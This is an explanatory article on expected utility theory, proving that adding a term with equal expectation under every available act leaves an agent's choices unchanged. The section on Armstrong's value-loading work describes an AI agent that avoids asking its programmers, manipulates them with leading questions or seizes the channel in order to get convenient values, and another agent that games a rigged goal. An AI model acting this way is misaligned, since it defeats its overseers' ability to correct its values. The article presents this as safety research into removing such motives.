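# When adding a quantity an agent cannot influence leaves its choices unchanged

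## Expected utility and the question of irrelevant terms

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine, so long as it has several options and prefers some results to others. Under expected utility theory, the orthodox view, the agent should score each possible result by how much it wants that result, average the scores for each option, weighting each score by the probability of its result, and choose the option with the highest average.

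Some terms can be added to an agent's utility function without changing any of its choices. Suppose an agent cares about its savings and about the weather on Neptune. When it picks a bank account, it can ignore the weather on Neptune because no account will change it. This is nearly obvious, but it is less obvious how generally the point applies, and in particular whether it still holds for quantities that the agent's choice does affect in some way.

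### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. An *act* is something the agent can choose at a given decision point, here taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. The *option set* is all the acts available at that point. A *state* is a way the world might be, apart from the agent's act, here rain or no rain. An *outcome* is what results from an act in a state. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home gets wet if it rains, while one who takes it stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather.

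Each outcome then gets a number, its *utility*, and each state gets a *probability*, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. With the encyclopedia's figures the problem looks like this:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The list of states must be complete and free of overlaps, so that exactly one state obtains. Every act must also be possible in every state. The walker, for example, can leave the umbrella at home in any weather.

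A *utility function*, written u, is the whole assignment of numbers to outcomes. The *expected utility* of an act a is the average of u over the outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

E(u | a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o, supposing the agent chooses a. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since it leads to the same outcome in both states, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take the umbrella.

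The formula does not specify where its probabilities and utilities come from. Many theorists read the probabilities as the agent's own degrees of confidence, but they can equally be objective chances or the confidence that the evidence would justify. Views of utility have varied more. Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him identified it with pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, so a higher number for one outcome than for another means only that the agent prefers the first. The agent need not be selfish. For someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner, the charity's gain has higher utility than the meal.

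### A bet worth 50 against a sure 49

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised the question of irrelevant terms in 2014 with a simpler example than the umbrella. An agent can either accept a bet that pays nothing if a fair coin lands heads and $100 if it lands tails, or take $49 for certain. Suppose its utility equals the number of dollars it receives. The bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the sure payment has 49, so the agent takes the bet.

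Setting utility equal to dollars is an assumption, and it describes most people poorly. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who turns down a 20% chance of £1,000, worth £200 on average, for a certain £100. This choice is consistent with maximising expected utility. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for this person, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 from the certain £100. For the coin bet, though, equating utility with dollars makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The narrow margin is also useful because the bet wins by only one unit, so any addition that favours the sure payment by more than one unit will change the choice.

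If we now add 7 to the utility of every outcome, the bet yields 7 or 107, which averages 57, and the sure payment yields 56. Both figures rise by 7, so the gap between them stays the same and the agent still bets.

This is to be expected, because the numbers exist to rank acts and the zero point of their scale is a convention, as it is for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with three holiday destinations. Somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Scores of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff represent these preferences. So do scores of 1, 4 and 5, because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from the worst to the best.

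Changing the utilities can change the best choice even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. In the umbrella example, the utilities could instead be 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. Dry and free is still best and wet is still worst. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

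That change also amounts to adding a quantity to the old scores. The quantity is −1 when the walker ends up dry and encumbered, +2 when wet, and −2 when dry and free. Averaged over the weather, it is −1 for taking the umbrella and +0.4 for leaving it. This difference of 1.4 in favour of leaving the umbrella outweighs the original lead of 1 for taking it. Both this addition and adding 7 everywhere preserve the order of the outcomes, but only this one changes the choice.

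### What else can one add?

The question is which additions leave the agent's choices unchanged. Call the added quantity v, so that the agent maximises the expectation of u + v instead of u. Trying four candidates for v on the coin bet shows most of the answer. In all four, someone tosses the coin whether or not the agent bets.

| Added quantity v | Bet | Sure payment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
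| 7, whatever happens | 57 | 56 | bet |
| 7 if the coin lands heads, whichever act the agent chose | 53.5 | 52.5 | bet |
| 7 if the agent takes the sure payment | 50 | 56 | sure payment |
| If the agent bets, −20 on heads and +20 on tails; otherwise 0 | 50 | 49 | bet |

In the second candidate, v varies with the coin, but the agent cannot influence it, so it adds 3.5 to both averages and leaves the choice unchanged. The third candidate changes the choice because it rewards the agent for declining the bet.

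Decision theorists have known a version of that second case since the 1950s. In *Games and Decisions*, a survey of game theory, Luce and Raiffa (1957) imagined a decision maker whose utility is linear in money and who will receive a $10 bonus if one particular state is the true one, regardless of the act chosen. The argument was that the bonus cannot affect the strategic side of the problem, so the ranking of the acts should not change. In a table with a row for each act and a column for each state, this means that adding a constant to every entry in a column should leave the ranking unchanged. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, attributes the condition to John Milnor, who studied rules for such problems axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation research memorandum.

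These writers were addressing a different problem, which was how to choose without any probabilities. They proposed the condition as a requirement for a good decision rule, and several well-known rules violate it. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies it automatically.

In the fourth candidate, which goes beyond the column version, the agent does influence v. If it bets, v will be either −20 or +20 instead of a certain 0, and the bet's possible outcomes spread from 0 or 100 to −20 or 120. The two possible changes cancel on average, so the bet is still worth 50 and the agent still prefers it to the sure 49. An agent can therefore have a great deal of control over a quantity and have no reason to take it into account.

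### Why Armstrong asked

Armstrong posed the question in this general form on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place. He offered it as a technical result he wanted to check before writing something longer on *value loading*, which means having an AI system learn its values from its programmers or other people instead of writing them all down in advance.

Value loading is difficult because a system that is still learning its values already acts on the ones it has. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an example taken from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent considers it equally likely that the right thing to produce is cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and it has inferred from past observations that they will answer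 "cake".

The agent does not ask, though one would hope that it would. If it asks, it will come to value cake alone and will bake one, for a utility of 1. If it does not ask, it will remain evenly split, cause three deaths, and count each at half value, for a utility of 1.5. It foresees that the answer would leave it wanting the thing that is harder to get, so it prefers to stay ignorant.

If cake had been the easy option, with three cakes on offer against one death, the same reasoning would have made the agent seek the answer, even at some loss of utility. A programmer wants neither tendency in a machine that is supposed to be learning. Armstrong also listed cruder ways a capable agent could get the values that suited it. It might ask people leading questions, or question them when they were tired. In the extreme, it might seize the communication channel and send itself the answers.

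The example depends on a particular way of combining uncertain values, and an agent built differently might not have this problem. The example still illustrates the general danger well enough. The agent has made no arithmetic error, and nobody has programmed it to resist correction.

Armstrong's proposed remedy was to compensate the agent. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a post that followed up the 2014 result, describes an agent whose utility is adjusted each time its values change, by an amount set so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change. Such an agent has no motive to block or cause a change in its values. The adjustment is a term added to utility, and anyone who adds terms to an agent's utility function needs to know which ones will leave its everyday decisions unchanged.

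Armstrong's answer is that adding v does not change the choice of an agent that maximises expected utility if v has the same expected value under every act available to the agent at that decision point.

The next section gives a short proof. The condition sorts the four candidates in the table correctly. The expected value of v is 7 under both acts in the first row, 3.5 under both in the second and 0 under both in the fourth, while in the third it is 0 for the bet and 7 for the sure payment. The condition requires only that the expected value of v be the same under every act, so v itself may vary from one act to another, and the agent may be able to influence it. It also requires an agent that chooses by expected value, and many people would instead take the $49 over a bet that could now cost them $20.

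## The condition and the proof

### Two versions of the condition

There are two senses in which an agent can be unable to influence a quantity, and both make the quantity safe to add. In the strong sense, no available act changes v at all: whatever state the world is in, v has the same value in that state under every act. The weather on Neptune is like this for someone choosing a bank account, and so is Luce and Raiffa's $10 bonus. In the weak sense, acts may change v but not its expected value:

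E(v | a) = E(v | b) for all available acts a and b

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin and the agent must name a side. Then v is +10 if the coin lands on that side and −10 if it doesn't.

| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Name tails | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The strong version fails here whichever way the coin lands, because switching sides always reverses v. But the weak version holds, because v has an expected value of 0 under both acts. An agent that gets one unit of u from saying "heads" will say "heads" with or without v.

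In this game the agent cannot even change the odds, because v is equally likely to be +10 or −10 whichever side the agent names. The weak version of the condition permits more influence. It still holds if the agent may also decline to play, which sets v to 0, because declining removes the risk in v but keeps its average at 0.

The strong version implies the weak one if the agent's choice does not alter the probabilities of the states. If v is the same in each state whatever the agent does, its average over the states is the same too. The weak version, unlike the strong one, can fail when the probabilities of the states change. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, naming heads gives v an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and naming tails gives −2, so adding v now gives heads an advantage of 4. Adding a quantity that depends only on the weather on Neptune still leaves the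 agent's choices unchanged, however likely the agent thinks a storm there is.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for agents that learn what to value while they act. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals what both think, and the learning process is *uninfluenceable*. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child's choice of parent changes the goal whenever the two disagree. But the child cannot predict which way, and the odds stay even whichever parent it asks, so the process is *unriggable* although the child influences it. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable,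 because the child in effect picks a career by picking whom to ask. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, though the second case shows that the reverse does not hold.

### The proof

Take any available act a. The description of each outcome needs enough detail to fix both u and v, so in the naming game it must include both the side the agent named and the side that came up. Then:

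E(u + v | a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × (u(o) + v(o))

= the sum of P(o | a) × u(o), plus the sum of P(o | a) × v(o)

= E(u | a) + E(v | a)

The first line is the definition of an expected value. The second multiplies out the bracket and regroups the terms, and the third applies the definition again to each sum. *Linearity of Expectation* by Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, part of an MIT textbook, proves the general rule for adding expected values in the same way.

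Now compare a with any other available act b. Subtracting one total from the other gives:

E(u + v | a) − E(u + v | b) = [E(u | a) − E(u | b)] + [E(v | a) − E(v | b)]

If the weak version of the condition holds, the last bracket is zero, so the gap between a and b is the same under u + v as under u. This is true for every pair of acts, so adding v leaves the whole ranking unchanged.

The proof does not need u and v to be independent, meaning that learning the value of one gives no information about the other, because a sum can be regrouped however its terms are related. Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with two fair dice that a hidden control makes act together. If the dice always show the same number, their sum is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12, with an average of 7. If the second die always shows 7 minus the first, the sum is always 7. The sum of two independent dice also averages 7.

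Their other example is a dinner party where n guests' hats get mixed up and each guest goes home with a random one. The guests' outcomes depend on one another, because if all but one have their own hats, the last must too. But each guest has a 1/n chance of getting the right hat, so the expected number who do is n × 1/n = 1, however large the party.

The coin bet behaves in the same way. One candidate for v in that example moved in step with the bet's payoff, widening the possible results to −20 and 120. If v instead adds 20 on heads and subtracts 20 on tails, the bet yields 20 or 80. This is far less risky, but the average is 50 in both cases, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either one.

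The result does not extend to multiplication, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. A fair die roll averages 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25, but the squared roll averages about 15.2. So a quantity with the same expectation under every act can still affect the choice if it multiplies part of the agent's utility or selects which utility function the agent has.

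Armstrong and colleagues give an example of such a selection. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to invert the goal, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the chance that its goal is a win for white is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still invert the goal, because it is much easier to lose a chess game on purpose than to win one. If it can win half its games but deliberately lose nearly all of them, inverting raises its expected reward from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The proof does not cover this case because the coin determines which utility function the agent has, rather than adding a quantity to a fixed one. The agent gains by controlling whether that function matches the side it plays.

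### What the proof assumes

Apart from the addition itself, the argument uses four assumptions:

- The agent ranks acts by expected value and by nothing else.
- The same probabilities go into E(u | a) and E(v | a).
- Both expected values are finite for every available act.
- The option set is the same after the addition as before it.

The condition depends on the agent's own probabilities. Suppose a designer believes, even correctly, that the coin in the naming game is fair, and adds v because its expectation would then always be 0. If the agent believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, it will count naming heads as worth 4 more than naming tails, and v may well determine its choice.

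The expectations must be finite because infinite ones cannot be subtracted. If E(v) were infinite under both acts, E(u + v) would be infinite under both too, whatever the difference in u. Statisticians who grade forecasts use the same result. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and the forecaster tries to keep the expected penalty low. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that adding a function of the outcome alone does not change the best forecast, provided that function has a finite expectation.

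The Brier score is an example of such a rule. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24 for forecasting 0.6 and 0.33 for forecasting 0.9. An extra penalty of 3 on rainy days raises both by 1.8, to 2.04 and 2.13. The honest forecast is still better by 0.09, because the forecaster cannot influence whether it rains.

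Finite expectations are not enough to keep choices unchanged if someone adds infinitely many terms. Lehman and colleagues describe a gambler who bets $10 on red at roulette and doubles the stake after every loss until red comes up. On a fair wheel the expected winnings from each spin are zero, so adding the winnings from any one spin, or from the first thousand, to the gambler's utility does not affect the choice of whether to play. But red eventually comes up with probability 1, and the gambler then leaves $10 ahead. Adding the winnings from all the spins therefore raises the expected utility of playing by 10 relative to not playing.

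The rule for adding infinitely many expectations requires the expected absolute values of the terms to have a finite sum. Here that sum is infinite, because the stake doubles with each bet while the chance of reaching that bet halves. The paradox also requires a gambler with unlimited money. Someone who can afford only three bets has a 7/8 chance of winning $10 and a 1/8 chance of losing $70, which averages to zero, as it should.

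### Why equal expectations are necessary

The proof shows that equal expectations are enough. They are also necessary, if v has to be harmless whatever utility function the agent has. Suppose E(v | a) is greater than E(v | b) for some pair of available acts. Then there is always a utility function whose ranking of the two acts v reverses, namely u = −v/2:

E(u | a) = −E(v | a)/2, which is less than −E(v | b)/2 = E(u | b), so b ranks above a.

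E(u + v | a) = E(v | a)/2, which is greater than E(v | b)/2 = E(u + v | b), so a ranks above b.

In the coin bet, one candidate for v was a bonus of 7 for taking the sure payment. The matching u is −3.5 for the sure payment and 0 for the bet. An agent with this u alone bets. Adding v raises the total for the sure payment from −3.5 to 3.5, so the agent takes the payment instead.

Adding v reverses the agent's preference between a and b whenever u puts b ahead of a by less than the difference in E(v). The utility function −v/2 is a strange one, but its only role is to guarantee that at least one such u exists. Somebody who adds a term without knowing the agent's utility function can therefore be sure of leaving its choices unchanged only if the term has the same expected value under every action.

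This result is similar in form to a well-known theorem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng et al. study reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards during training to guide the learner. They identify one form of extra reward that never changes which behaviour is best, and prove that any other form may change it unless one assumes more about the problem.

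Knowing the probabilities is one such further assumption. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider a program whose action in some situation can have several results. A designer can raise the reward for one result and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward for that action in that situation stays constant. This is the weak version of the condition applied to a single step. The permitted changes depend on how likely each result is, so a change that keeps the expected reward constant in one environment may alter it in another. Skalse and colleagues also note that the reward for an impossible transition can be anything. Similarly, v can take any finite value in outcomes that have probability zero under every available act.

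### How much difference is harmless for a given u

For one particular u, equal expectations are more than the agent needs. Suppose a is ahead of b under u. It stays ahead as long as:

E(v | b) − E(v | a) < E(u | a) − E(u | b)

E(v) may be higher for the leading act by any amount, or higher for the trailing act by less than the leading act's margin. To preserve the whole ranking, this must hold for every pair of acts in which one leads, and E(v) must be equal for any two acts that tie.

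Add a third option to the coin bet, a certain $30:

| | E(u) | E(v) | E(u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Take $49 | 49 | 0.9 | 49.9 |
| Take $30 | 30 | 15 | 45 |

Adding v leaves the ranking unchanged, although v gives the worst option 15 units more than the best, because the best option leads by 20 without v. If v added 1.1 instead of 0.9 to the value of taking the $49, the agent would take it, because the margin there is only 1. So the size of v alone is a poor guide to whether it changes a choice.

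If only the agent's top choice matters, a rough test is enough. The choice stays the same if the largest difference in E(v) between any two acts is smaller than the best act's lead over the runner-up. In reinforcement learning, this lead is called the *action gap*. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why programs often perform close to the optimum while their estimates of each action's value are still far off. Estimation errors shift each action's score, as v does, but they change the top choice only if they overturn the best action's lead.

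Kolomeytsev (2026) gives the bound in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*. If no score is off by more than some amount, the top choice can change only where the action gap is at most twice that amount. The factor is two because errors can lower the best act's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. In the original coin bet the gap is 1, so errors smaller than 0.5 cannot change the choice. An error of exactly 0.5 in each direction ties the options at 49.5.

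At a tie the action gap is zero, so even a tiny difference in v between the tied actions can determine the choice. If the sure payment is $50 instead of $49, the agent is indifferent between it and the bet, and a v that favours the payment by a thousandth of a unit will make the agent choose the payment every time.

Adding a term can change an agent's choices even if the term's weight is tiny. With finitely many acts and no ties, a small enough weight prevents this for any v with finite expectations. But ties may be common. An agent whose utility depends only on money is indifferent between all the ways of earning the same sum, so the added term alone decides among them.

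### The condition depends on the available acts

The condition requires E(v) to be the same only for acts within one option set, so E(v) may differ from one decision point to another. If v averages 0 whatever the agent does on Monday, and 500 whatever it does on Tuesday, the agent can ignore v on both days, at least when it treats each day's choice separately.

Removing options never breaks the condition, because expectations that are equal across a set are equal across any subset. Letting the agent randomise doesn't break it either, because if the agent rolls a die to choose between a and b, its expected v is an average of two equal numbers. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about the child whose parents are equally likely to give either answer, who cannot shift the odds by choosing at random whom to ask.

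Adding an option can make v affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent in the naming game is indifferent between the two sides, with u = 0 for both, but can now give up 4 units of u to see how the coin has landed before naming a side. Looking guarantees that v will be +10. Without v, the agent would not look, because −4 is less than 0. With v, it looks, because looking is worth −4 + 10 = 6 and naming a side blind is still worth 0. v itself has not changed, and E(v) is still the same for naming heads blind and naming tails blind, but looking raises E(v) from 0 to 10, so the condition fails. If looking reduced u by 12 instead, the condition would still fail, but the agent would guess blind with or without v, because −12 + 10 is less than 0.

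Forecasters run into this problem when their forecasts can affect events. The standard theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no such effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption, using public predictions about the stock market as an example. They find that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from the forecaster's beliefs.

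Adding a function of the outcome alone can also change the forecaster's choice when the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose that publishing a 10% chance of a bank run produces a 10% chance of a run, and publishing a 50% chance produces a 50% chance. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.25 for the 50% forecast, so the forecaster publishes 10%. Subtracting 1 from the penalty whenever a run occurs changes the expected penalties to −0.01 and −0.25. The forecaster then does better by publishing 50%, which makes a run five times as likely. The same adjustment would not change a weather forecaster's choice, because the forecast does not affect the weather.

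## When two utility functions count as the same

In the coin bet, adding 7 to utility whenever the coin lands heads left the agent's choice unchanged. This appears to contradict the best-known theorem about utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. According to the theorem, an agent's preferences determine its utility function up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means the only changes allowed are multiplying every utility by a fixed positive number and adding a fixed number to every result. Adding 7 only on heads is not such a transformation, because it doesn't add the same number to every outcome.

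There is no contradiction, because the theorem concerns a far wider range of choices than any real agent faces.

### The theorem and its lotteries

The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is about an agent that ranks lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It assumes four things about the ranking:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
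- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third prize does not change which is better.

An agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function. Any other utility function whose expected values give the same ranking is a positive affine transformation of that one.

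The set of lotteries has to be very large. Any two lotteries in it can themselves be prizes in a further lottery, at any odds, so the agent must rank many lotteries that nobody will ever offer it. In the coin bet, if the description of each outcome includes how the coin landed, there are four outcomes:

| Outcome | u | u + v |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, heads | 0 | 7 |
| Bet, tails | 100 | 100 |
| Sure payment, heads | 49 | 56 |
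| Sure payment, tails | 49 | 49 |

A positive affine transformation keeps outcomes with equal utilities equal. Adding v does not, because $49 with heads and $49 with tails both have utility 49 under u, but have utilities 56 and 49 under u + v. So, by the theorem, some choice must distinguish u from u + v. One example is the choice between $49 with a coin certain to land heads and $49 with a coin certain to land tails. An agent with utility u is indifferent, while an agent with utility u + v prefers heads. The agent in the example never gets this choice, because both of its options come with a 50% chance of heads and therefore the same 3.5 expected units of v.

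The fewer choices one considers, the more one can add to u without changing any of them:

| Range of choices | What one can always add to u |
|---|---|
| All lotteries over outcomes | One constant, the same for every outcome |
| All acts over states with fixed probabilities | A separate constant for each state |
| The acts available to one agent | Any v with the same expected value under each of those acts |

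In the last row, a function can also agree with u even if no such addition turns one into the other. For example, an agent whose utility is the square of the number of dollars also takes the coin bet, since 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 is more than 49² = 2,401. We can therefore infer very little about an agent's utility function from a single choice between two options.

### A separate constant for each state

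The middle row covers most of the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, and the agent ranks all acts, including ones that nobody could perform. One of the encyclopedia's examples is an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

Take the umbrella problem again, calling the dry state "sun", and subtract 100 from the utility of every outcome in rain:

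| Act | Rain (0.6) | Sun (0.4) | Expected utility | After subtracting 100 in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | −55 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 | −56 |
| Get wet in any weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |

Every act loses 60 units because every act has the same 0.6 chance of rain. Any acts added to the table would each lose 60 as well, so the ranking stays the same.

Economists call a utility function *state-dependent* if the value of a prize depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, mention insurance for irreplaceable things such as life, health and heirlooms, where money may be worth more or less after the loss. They state the uniqueness result for this setting. Write w(x, s) for the contribution of prize x in state s to the value of an act, with the probability of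 s already multiplied in. Another function represents the same ranking of acts if and only if it has the form

c × w(x, s) + d(s)

where c is a positive number common to all states and d(s) is any number for each state. Subtracting 100 in rain amounts to setting d(rain) = −60 and d(sun) = 0. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, gives the same result for prizes such as sums of money or bundles of goods, provided that at least three states matter to the agent.

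If the agent can also compare prizes across states, the constant added must be the same in every state. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan who compares watching the match in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. For the walker, having the umbrella was worth 5 whether rain or sun was certain. Subtracting 100 in rain changes these values to −95 in rain and 5 in sun, so a walker who could choose the weather would now choose sun.

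### Multiplying the utilities in one state

Multiplying the utilities in one state, by contrast, can change the agent's choice, because it changes how much that state counts. If we halve the walker's utilities in rain, taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5 and leaving it is still worth 4, so the walker now leaves it at home.

A change in the probabilities can undo the effect of halving the utilities in rain. If the walker also gives rain a probability of 0.75, taking the umbrella is worth 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125, and leaving it is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Both values are 0.625 times the originals, as is the value of every other act. So this walker ranks all acts the same way as a walker who has the original utilities and gives rain a probability of 0.6.

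Replacing the probability p of a state with q has no effect on choices if one multiplies the utilities in that state by p/q. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) illustrates this with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on whether an event occurs. Suppose a foreign coin is worth one dollar if the event occurs and two dollars if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a probability of one half, and who values dollars equally either way, will bet dollars on it at even odds. They will also trade two coins payable if the event occurs for one coin payable if it does not. An observer who assumes that coins have a constant value will infer from this trade that the event has a probability of one third.

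Savage's axioms are usually said to yield a unique probability function for each agent, but they do so only on the assumption that utility does not depend on the state. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that no ranking of acts can confirm this assumption. One could describe all agents who satisfy the axioms as believing that every state is equally likely, and attribute all their differences to utility. Agents' values are easier to recover, because within any state whose prizes affect an agent's choices, these alternative descriptions preserve the order of the prizes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. They leave open how much a gap in one state matters compared with a gap in another, and whether the agent would rather be in one state or the other.

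### Inferring beliefs and values from bets

The practical difficulty is clearest in a case Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone tries to learn what he thinks of her chances by letting him bet on the result. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines several ways her death might change what money is worth to him.

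Suppose he thinks the operation has an even chance of success, but he would enjoy money half as much if she died. He will value a dollar paid if it succeeds as much as two dollars paid if it fails, and the observer will conclude that he puts the chance of success at two thirds. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will not bet on failure at any odds, and the observer will conclude that he thinks failure is impossible.

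Some changes do show up in his bets. If her death would make him more cautious, so that x dollars would be worth only √x units to him, his apparent beliefs will depend on the size of the prize. He might have to choose between a bet on failure and a bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of $100, he prefers to bet on the 10% event, which gives him an expected utility of 10 units rather than 5. With a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on failure, which gives him 1.5 units rather than 0.9. No single set of probabilities with state-independent utility explains both choices.

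An additive term that an agent cannot influence has no effect on his choices, so an observer cannot detect it from them. Suppose Mr Smith would enjoy money just as much if his wife died, but her death would lower his utility by 1,000 units. If she has a 50% chance of survival, this lowers the expected utility of every bet by 500, so he bets exactly like a husband who does not care whether she lives. The difference would appear if he could hire a surgeon who raised her chances to 60%, because this would add 100 units to his expected utility and nothing to the indifferent husband's.

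One response is to ask about hypothetical choices. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) supplement the agent's actual preferences with those it would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. For example, the observer could ask Mr Smith how he would bet if he knew that the chances were even. If he would still trade two dollars on failure for one on success, the difference comes from his utilities, and his real estimate is one half. If he would now trade one for one, money is worth the same to him either way, and his real estimate is two thirds. The method requires his tastes to be the same in the hypothetical case as in the real one.

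Karni and Mongin, in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), object that the result depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so the method does not guarantee a unique answer. The observer stipulates even chances but cannot tell from Mr Smith's answers whether he reasoned with them. Karni and Schmeidler also require the agent to rank lotteries that give the same state different probabilities. Their football fan might say, before hearing the forecast, that he will go to the stadium only if the chance of rain is below 10%.

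Such comparisons need not be purely hypothetical if the agent can influence the state. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, which changes the odds of a long life and reveals a preference between the two sets of odds. The economist Jacques Drèze had argued in 1961 that choices of this kind make it possible to separate beliefs from values. Drèze and Rustichini (2004), in *State-Dependent Utility and Decision Theory*, show that choices determine the set of probabilities open to the agent if the agent can shift them in enough independent directions. If it can shift them in only some directions, its choices determine that set only partly.

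Influence may also fail to help if it takes effort that the observer cannot see. Baccelli's 2021 paper compares two descriptions of an agent facing an act that pays 49, 25 or 1. In one, the agent has linear utility and the probabilities are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the act is worth a certain 25. In the other, the agent works to improve the odds to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but the effort reduces the utility of each prize to the square root of the prize. The expected utility is then (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is again the utility of a certain 25. One can construct a matching pair for every act, so the observer cannot tell from the agent's bets whether it has any influence.

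### A universe with humans in it

Armstrong's example of an irrelevant term concerns the narrowest range of choices, those open to a particular kind of agent. Let v take the same value in every universe that contains humans and vary in any way among the others. For example, v could be 0 in a universe with humans and equal the number of ringed planets in a universe without them. A human who maximises u could then just as well maximise u + v, because the universe contains at least one human whatever that person does, so v is 0.

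For this to work, "universe" has to mean the whole of history. If v depended on whether humans exist a thousand years from now, some people could affect it, for example by starting or preventing a war. Armstrong also set aside *acausal trade*, in which agents with no causal contact coordinate by predicting one another's choices. A human who took part in it might have reason to care about what happens in universes without humans.

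The functions u and u + v are equivalent only for some agents. An alien engineer who could build or dismantle planetary rings in a universe without humans could act quite differently under u + v than under u. So could a being that had to choose which universe to create. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers choices like the creator's because it concerns preferences over lotteries on all outcomes, so under the theorem u and u + v are different functions.

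### One utility function or two?

One view is that u and u + v are the same utility function whenever they lead to the same choices. Armstrong's post begins from this view, on the grounds that a utility function exists to guide decisions. The view fits the theory of *revealed preference*, popular among economists, according to which preferences merely represent how an agent chooses or is disposed to choose. It also explains why nobody worries whether the coin bet is "really" worth 50 or 57.

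The other view is that the two functions express different values, even though this agent would make the same choices under either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, rather than the choices themselves. On this view, the grieving Mr Smith and the indifferent one have different preferences even if they place the same bets all their lives. Baccelli argues in the 2015 paper that any complete solution to the problem of identifying beliefs needs preferences that go beyond choices. The drawback is having to rely on evidence such as what people say they would prefer, which they may report carelessly or dishonestly when their answers have no consequences.

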